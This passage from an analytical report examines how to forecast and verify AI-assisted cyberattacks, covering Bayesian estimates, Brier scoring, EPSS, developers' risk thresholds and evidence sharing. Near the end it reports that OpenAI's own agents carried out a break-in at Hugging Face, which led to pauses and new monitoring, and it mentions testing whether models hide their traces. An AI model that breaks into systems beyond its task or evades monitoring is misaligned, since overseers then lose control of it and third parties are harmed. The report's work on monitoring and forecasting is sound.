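| 4 | 2.7 | 1.03 |

Collecting more reports doesn't bring the analysts' estimates closer together. If reports continue at the same pace for five years, the analysts will have 30 reports in 60 months. Their estimates will be 2.5 attacks a month at 20% visibility and 0.65 at 80%. These are further apart in relative terms than the earlier estimates, because the prior pulled both of those towards 2 and its influence fades as reports accumulate. After five years, an analyst who assumed the wrong visibility will be confident in a wrong estimate.

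Analysts who don't know the visibility can update under each plausible value and publish the range. They can also average the results, but the average may depend on the prior in ways that are easy to miss. If 20% and 80% visibility seemed equally likely at first, the 3 reports make 20% about twice as likely as 80%, and the combined estimate is 1.8 attacks a month. But 20% is more likely only because the analysts had expected 12 attacks. If they had expected 4, the same reports would make 80% more likely. This dependence on the prior is another reason to estimate visibility from a separate source.

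The calculation also assumes that attacks happen independently and at a steady rate. One criminal who runs three campaigns in a week breaks that assumption, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated value.

### Several reports of one attack

Both calculations go wrong if analysts count the same attack more than once. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, more than four per incident. At that rate, the 3 attacks in the example would have about 13 reports. An analyst who entered 13 instead of 3 would estimate 6.8 attacks a month at 20% visibility, three times the correct figure.

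Repeated coverage can also make analysts too sure that AI took part. Suppose again, with invented figures, that the prior is 50% and that there is a 30% chance of a report if attackers are using the capability and a 5% chance of a mistaken report if they aren't. A report is then six times as likely if they are using it, so one report raises the probability from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%.

Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and raise the probability to 99.5%. But if three newspapers rely on the same company's announcement, the second and third articles would have appeared whether the company was right or wrong, so the probability should stay at 86%. A victim's own logs would be much better evidence than a tenth article about GTG-1002, because they could have shown that Anthropic's account was wrong.

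### Separating attempts from success

A count of break-ins combines two numbers:

break-ins = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

As an invented example, say break-ins double from 10 to 20. Attackers may have gone from 100 attempts to 200 and still succeeded 10% of the time, or they may have made 100 attempts both times and doubled their success rate to 20%. Both explanations give the same count, so even perfect records of break-ins could not show which one is right.

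Expected harm rises equally whether the number of attempts or the success rate doubles, but analysts checking a capability evaluation need to know which one happened. A better model should mainly raise the chance of success on a given target. The number of attempts depends more on cost, access and how many criminals are interested. If attempts doubled and the success rate stayed the same, the rise in break-ins does little to confirm a prediction that the model would make attackers more skilful.

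Most sources record only part of what analysts need. Honeypots and AI companies mostly see attempts, while incident-response companies mostly see attacks that worked.

Little data on AI attacks is public. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees were attacked with AI in the two years to October 2025, or on how many of those suffered a data breach as a result.

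Attackers' own records are the best source because they can contain both failures and successes. The Cairn attacker who tried more than 1,200 websites and got into more than 100 had a success rate of roughly 8%. If investigators later found that a similar attacker using a newer model had got into 200 out of 1,200 similar sites, that would be reasonable evidence of a higher success rate. They would still have to confirm some of the break-ins with victims and check that the second attacker hadn't chosen easier targets.

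### Scoring forecasts

Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can calculate a Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters average their scores over many forecasts.

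Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. One who exaggerates to 100% can expect 0.30, and one who hedges at 50% will get 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, about 20% of those given a 20% chance happen, and so on. But if 4% of software flaws are attacked each month, somebody who gives every flaw a 4% chance is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell anyone which flaws to patch first.

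Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* points out that nobody can measure calibration from a single event, and ten events are hardly better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, but such events really happen only half the time. There is still a 17% chance that seven or more will happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen. With 100 forecasts, the two forecasters are easy to tell apart. An evaluator who accepted a forecaster whenever at least 60 of the events happened would misjudge either one less than 3% of the time.

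Having many forecasts helps only if they are mostly independent. A hundred predictions about what criminals will do with one model could all fail if its developer withdrew it, and that would be closer to one wrong forecast than to a hundred independent ones.

When a forecast is worded vaguely, people can disagree about whether it came true. The NCSC called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely", which corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. The forecast's Brier score is 0.49 if the Cairn attacks count as advanced, and 0.09 if they don't and nothing else qualifies before the deadline. Google's forecast of autonomous attacks has no Brier score because Google gave no probability.

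A forecaster can also get a good average score by answering easy questions. Someone who gives a 99% chance every month that some criminal somewhere will use AI will score almost perfectly without any skill. Evaluators should compare each score with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the coming year will resemble the last one.

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

In one part of cybersecurity, forecasters already check their predictions against outcomes and correct them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes new scores every day for all published flaws. Defenders use the scores to decide what to patch first, since few organisations can patch everything.

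*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version in detail. That version used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the company whose software contained it, words in its official description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code for exploiting it. Published exploit code was the most informative category.

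Scores can change quickly as new information arrives. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 3.5% a week later and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws the following March.

Security companies and non-profit organisations run sensors on networks around the world that detect attempts to exploit known flaws. For the third version, they supplied outcome data consisting of 6.4 million observations from July 2016 to the end of 2022. Each observation records that attackers targeted a particular flaw on a particular day. The observations covered 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published.

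Jacobs and colleagues count any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore can't show whether attackers are becoming more successful. But if people patch a flaw because of its high score, the prediction still counts as correct when attackers try to exploit it and fail, so a successful warning is less likely to look like a false alarm.

The sensors mostly detect attacks they have already been programmed to recognise, and they cover internet-facing computers better than medical devices or industrial equipment. They also can't reliably distinguish criminals from researchers.

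Jacobs and colleagues trained the third version on data up to 31 October 2022, had it make predictions on 1 December, and compared them with what happened over the next 30 days. Testing on later data matters because a model can appear to predict events that were in its training data.

EPSS's Brier score was 0.0162. Jacobs and colleagues call this very low, but low scores are less impressive when the event is rare. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 of about 192,000 flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS improved on that by roughly 60%. Jacobs and colleagues also grouped the predictions by probability and plotted them against how often attackers targeted the flaws in each group. The two matched closely, which is more direct evidence of good calibration than the Brier score.

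The accuracy of the third version slowly declined over the next two years, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The company, which employs some of the system's creators, helped release a fourth version in March 2025. The fourth version added data sources, including malware activity and detections on individual computers, and had evidence of attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws a month.

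The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. On the same data from May 2026, the fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633. The gain is large, but the developer measured it and also sells support for the system.

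Outsiders can't fully check such results. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the data, model or source code behind EPSS. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) states that EPSS "has known inaccurate values" and proposes another measure to use alongside it.

Because the scores are public, outsiders can still compare them with later events. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, did this for the fourth version. They ranked flaws by score 30 days after publication, selected the top 5%, and checked which ones CISA added to its catalogue in the next 180 days. They did the same with CVSS, a widely used severity score from 0 to 10.

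| Flaws published | Later added to CISA's catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

EPSS did much better in 2025. CVSS gave thousands of flaws the same score of 9.8, so most of its list depended on how the researchers broke ties, but even the most favorable tie-breaking would have caught only 9. The apparent reversal in 2026 is very uncertain. Different tie-breaking could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches, and even if the flaws are independent, catching 3 out of 11 is consistent with a true rate between 6% and 61%.

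The test also isn't quite fair to EPSS, which predicts exploitation attempts within 30 days, not additions to a government list. When Jacobs and colleagues checked their sensor data against CISA's catalogue in December 2022, the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the flaws attackers were targeting. Analysts who check predictions against the catalogue alone would therefore mark many good ones as false alarms.

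### Why forecasts of AI misuse lack this kind of feedback

EPSS learns from evidence on about 12,000 exploited flaws every month, while Miessler's database of AI-assisted attacks has only 289 incidents in total. Splitting those incidents by model, technique and type of victim would leave most groups with a handful of cases or none.

The flaws that nobody exploits are just as useful for training. Every published flaw has an identification number, so EPSS's developers know which of the more than 318,000 flaws had no recorded attempts. Nobody has a similar list of occasions when an attacker could have used AI but didn't, so analysts can count incidents but can't easily calculate how likely one was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to get around this by dividing incident counts by proxies for how much people use a type of system. This is sensible, but its accuracy depends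 on the proxies.

The sensors behind EPSS also record outcomes automatically, usually without needing information about the attacker. AI misuse is recorded only if somebody investigates, recognises the AI's role and decides to publish.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that media attention can make incidents appear to rise along with AI use. Once AI is routine, journalists may stop covering individual cases. The paper also points out that companies that spend more on detection find more violations, a problem Guru and colleagues acknowledged in their own data. A forecasting model trained on such data might predict news coverage or detection budgets instead of attacks.

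AI models also change faster than the evidence accumulates. Jacobs and colleagues found that a year of training data worked slightly better than shorter or longer periods. A year of AI incidents is very little data, and by the end of that year attackers may be using much more capable models. AISI took only three months to revise its doubling time estimate from 8 months to 4.7, but it could run new tests whenever it wanted.

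Forecasters can get more feedback by asking many small questions repeatedly. For example, they could choose 20 attack techniques and forecast every month whether a particular honeypot network will record an AI agent using each one. That would produce 240 scored forecasts a year, though related techniques would often rise and fall together. They could also forecast outcomes that can be measured without identifying AI use, such as the share of new flaws that attackers target within 30 days of publication. EPSS's sensors already collect the data for this. If that share rose steeply soon after AI scores on exploit-writing tests improved a lot, the rise would be worth investigating.

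## Changing tests, safeguards and information sharing

A revised forecast doesn't always justify a different decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to restrict access to a model's hacking abilities. The restriction would cost legitimate users $2 million a year, and it would prevent $20 million in losses if attackers are using those abilities (invented figures). The restriction is worthwhile if the probability that attackers are using them is above 2/20, or 10%, so a revised forecast that stays above 10% doesn't change the decision.

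If six months without a public report lower that probability from 50% to 41%, the developer should still impose the restriction. If they lower it to 9%, because a report would have been very likely, the probability is just below the level at which the restriction is worth its cost. If the restriction would stop only half the losses, the break-even probability is 20%. Developers should work out the break-even probability before the evidence comes in, because an inconvenient result is then harder to explain away.

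### Matching the change to the diagnosis

| Finding | Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The best models pass a test every time | Build a harder test, and keep the old one for weaker models | Evaluators |
| Attackers use a technique that no test covers | Add a test for it | Evaluators |
| Models pass the test, but real attempts fail against defended networks | Add defenders to the range | Evaluators |
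| A model below the danger threshold has caused the harm that the threshold should have prevented | Lower the threshold | The developer's leadership or board |
| Attackers get past the safeguards | Tighten access or improve monitoring | The developer, or a government that can order it |
| Safeguards mostly block defenders, and attackers get the same help elsewhere | Give vetted defenders more access | The developer |
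| Few attackers have tried | Lower the near-term forecast, but keep testing | Forecasters |
| Nobody can tell whether the attacks happened | Fund better detection | Governments and other funders |

An old test can stay useful after the best models have mastered it. Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models, so evaluators who want to know what those attackers can do should keep running older ranges on such models. When evaluators replace a test, they should run both versions on the same models for a while. Otherwise, if a model scores 90% on the old version and its successor scores 60% on the new one (invented figures), they can't tell whether the successor is worse or the test is harder.

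Zero Energy already has automated protection software, so the next step would be to add a team that responds to alarms. attacksurfaceai suggests setting AI attackers against AI defenders and testing how well models avoid leaving traces. Testing for traces would also help forecasters, because if models get much better at hiding, analysts should lower their estimates of visibility and treat a lack of reports as weaker evidence.

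Raising a threshold needs more caution than lowering it. If few attacks followed a model's release because safeguards prevented more, a developer that raised the threshold and removed the safeguards would increase the risk of attacks.

Relaxing access restrictions only for defenders is safer, but it requires knowing who they are. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fake their credentials or change employers, and that checking applicants by hand is hard on a large scale.

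Tightening access in advance may matter less for hosted models with good logs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which criticizes OpenAI's thresholds, argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument fails for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that attackers have already downloaded. A campaign can also grow faster than a company can react, as in the PaperCut attacks.

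### How developers' frameworks use attack evidence

In its report of 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers continuously update their threat models with threat intelligence, incident reports, security research and test results. A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, how, and with what result. The report does not set an interval for these updates or specify any finding that would require a developer to change anything.

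Attack evidence plays a much smaller role when developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends basing that decision on several evaluations, but acknowledges that it is unclear which combination is enough. It also leaves open how test performance translates into risk. A developer could follow this advice, learn from an incident report that its threat model was wrong, and still have no agreed rule for what to do about the threshold.

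The thresholds also neglect some of the attackers who matter most. According to the Forum, the frameworks focus on help for people with little skill and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda look like such groups.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and have little connection to empirical evidence. It proposes using Bayesian networks, which split a risk into linked quantities and estimate each from the ones it depends on. For phishing, these could include how many messages criminals send and how many recipients respond. New evidence about one quantity then changes the estimate of the whole risk.

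Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50 extra break-ins a year. Attackers make 2,000 attempts a year with its model, which raises their success rate by 2 percentage points, so the model causes an estimated 40 extra break-ins (all invented figures). Investigators then discover that attackers actually make 3,000 attempts. The estimate rises to 60, and the developer has to act even though the model's test scores haven't changed. Under a threshold based only on capability, the discovery would have made no difference. However, attempts and uplift are both hard to measure, and the Forum gives a similar reason for preferring capability thresholds, the most common type.

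Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to this in its wording. In version 3.0 of the company's framework, which Jackson and colleagues quote, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed, so threat intelligence is relevant. But the threshold doesn't specify an amount of harm, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what evidence would be enough.

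Magic, a company that develops AI for writing software, does set a numerical threshold. One of its criteria is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. Analysts could compare that threshold with estimates like those DeepMind's researchers made for thirteen famous attacks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The Forum's report lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the report came out eleven days before Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. Jackson and colleagues mention that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers.

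In the policy, under the heading of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic names threat intelligence as a way to track jailbreaks. It has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the relevant threat models and the evidence Anthropic considered, so Anthropic can use threat intelligence there but doesn't have to.

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers' systems already pose. In each report, Anthropic must also reconsider some of its earlier decisions to use models internally, given what it has learned since. A check of past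 forecasts about attackers would fit well there, but Anthropic hasn't committed to one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what attackers will do next, but it also means Anthropic doesn't have to act on any particular finding about cyberattacks.

Reviewing attack evidence every three to six months seems about right, since many cases take two months or more to become public. More frequent reviews aren't always better. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequency over quality.

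### Why OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main document on severe risks. Its highest level of cyber capability is Critical, and the level below is High. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
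- It can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Both describe what a model can do, so a model can be Critical before anyone has attacked anything with it.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected scores to keep rising, so it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity risk.

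On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

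*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* lists three types of evidence, all about the model itself: public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments. There could hardly have been evidence of criminals using Astra, since OpenAI hadn't released it. OpenAI also said that Astra had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The public benchmark results support only part of the definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which supplies the patches and covers only one component of Chrome. That is strong evidence of skill at writing exploits, but not of skill at finding unknown flaws or attacking many different systems. Evidence for the rest of the definition had to come from OpenAI's private benchmarks and experts, which outsiders can't easily check. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy test later gave some independent support for the part of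 the definition about whole attacks.

OpenAI was right to act while it was still unsure, because a few weeks' pause does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But it could have added a prediction to the designation, such as a 30% chance (an invented figure) that investigators will document attackers using Astra against a hardened target within a year. Others could then have checked OpenAI's view of the danger against whether such attacks followed. The designation alone is almost impossible to test, because OpenAI can credit its safeguards if no attacks follow.

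A real attack, carried out by OpenAI's own agents, changed the company's practices that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the larger changes that followed, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also isolated its test environments better and monitored more of its training and testing. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for these changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports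 that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules would be worth copying for threat intelligence. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A developer could use a slower version for outside attacks. If analysts found signs that attackers were getting serious help from a model, and couldn't rule it out within 30 days, the developer would tighten access until they could.

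### Obstacles to sharing evidence

Outside analysts often can't apply such a rule because AI companies, victims and security companies hold the evidence, and they have several reasons not to share it.

Provider logs contain private conversations, including those of customers wrongly flagged as attackers. Companies can remove names and addresses or replace them with hashes, but hashed internet addresses can be recovered. IPv4, the older and still common type, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone with a fast computer can hash all of them and look for a match.

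Commercial interests also affect what companies publish. Publishing a case of misuse can make a company look vigilant, but it also shows that criminals use its product. The company that reports the most misuse may look the least safe, even if it reports the most because it is best at detecting it.

Police and incident-response companies may keep a case secret while they pursue the attacker, and a victim may require its investigators to keep it confidential. A continuing investigation is a good reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the case permanently.

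Attackers can learn what to avoid from a detailed account of how investigators recognised an earlier attacker. Anthropic's policy lets it remove information from its public Risk Reports if people could use that information to cause harm, but it must disclose the removal and aims to give a brief reason. Security companies could do the same in their threat reports, so that readers know when an omission is deliberate.

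### Voluntary sharing, legal duties and an exchange

Developers can share evidence without waiting for a new law. Sharing would have helped with the attack on Mexican government agencies, where Anthropic and OpenAI each had logs of only part of the operation. Anthropic's (2026) history of policy updates includes an October 2024 plan for a rapid process to share threat intelligence with relevant partners. The Frontier Model Forum considers information about misuse valuable for updating safeguards, but lists trust between organisations, legal limits, privacy and commercial sensitivities as difficulties in sharing it. The main weakness of voluntary sharing is that each company decides what to leave out, so when a company reports nothing, analysts can't tell whether nothing happened.

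Legal duties reduce that freedom. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California's act, as signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

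These duties mainly cover severe incidents. California's definition largely concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so GTG-1002's thefts from a few organisations probably wouldn't qualify. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But forecasters need many ordinary cases, including failed attacks, and neither law would provide those even if every developer complied.

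attacksurfaceai proposes that governments found an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. It would combine evidence about AI agents from model providers, cloud companies and others who run the infrastructure that agents use. Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for data on online scams. Cloud companies would be especially valuable members, because attackers who avoid hosted models may still rent machines to run their own. With combined evidence, attacksurfaceai suggests, a government could order more safeguards or access controls for a model that had significantly helped in many attacks.

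The proposal doesn't specify whether companies would have to join. If joining were voluntary, the exchange would have the same weakness as other voluntary sharing. Sharing evidence could also make estimates of unseen attacks less reliable, because members' lists would no longer be independent. The exchange should therefore record which members found each attack before seeing anyone else's evidence.

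The most useful arrangement would probably combine a legal reporting duty with an information exchange. The law could require every large provider to submit a few monthly counts, such as accounts banned for hacking and harmful requests refused, even when a count is zero. The exchange could hold the sensitive details and let only approved investigators see them. Forecasters would then have regular figures on attempted misuse, which they now mostly lack, and companies wouldn't have to publish customers' conversations.

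### A minimum record for an outside audit

Some developers already keep part of the record an auditor would need. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to its safety documentation for Astra. On 22 September, OpenAI reported there that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

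An outsider auditing one full cycle also needs to know the prediction about attackers and its outcome. The example below continues the invented prediction about small companies with unmonitored networks, and all its results are also invented.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | The full wording and probability, published before the period starts | 15 December 2026: a 65% chance that one incident-response company finds at least 8 AI-run takeovers from 2027 |
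| Test conditions | Model version, budget, number of attempts, safeguards and defences | The model finished The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts, with safeguards off and no defenders |
| Evidence searched | Every source consulted, including those with no relevant cases, and any gaps | 200 case files, of which 60 lacked usable logs; one AI company refused to search its records |
| Verdict | The result under the agreed rule, and who judged it | 5 cases found, so the prediction failed; an outside investigator judged it |
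| Revision | The old and new estimates, with reasons | The chance of at least 8 cases the following year falls from 65% to 50%, because few criminals seem to have adopted the model |
| Decision | What changed or stayed the same, who decided, why, and when they will review it | The developer's safety chief keeps the access rules; the evaluators add a monitored network to the range; review in six months |

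An auditor could use this record to check whether the missing logs explain the failure. The 140 usable files contained 5 cases. At the same rate, all 200 would contain about 7, still fewer than 8. But the margin is small, so a large cut in the forecast would be hard to justify.

If a prediction is too sensitive to publish, the forecaster can publish a hash of it and show the text to the auditor later. The auditor should also recheck a sample of the case files, including some that the analysts classified as ordinary break-ins, because a biased analyst could have misclassified them.

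Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports are a good starting point for auditing forecasts. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see nearly everything, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the company has heavily redacted a report on a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. An auditor of forecasts would also have to judge whether the evidence supported the decision, including any decision to change nothing.
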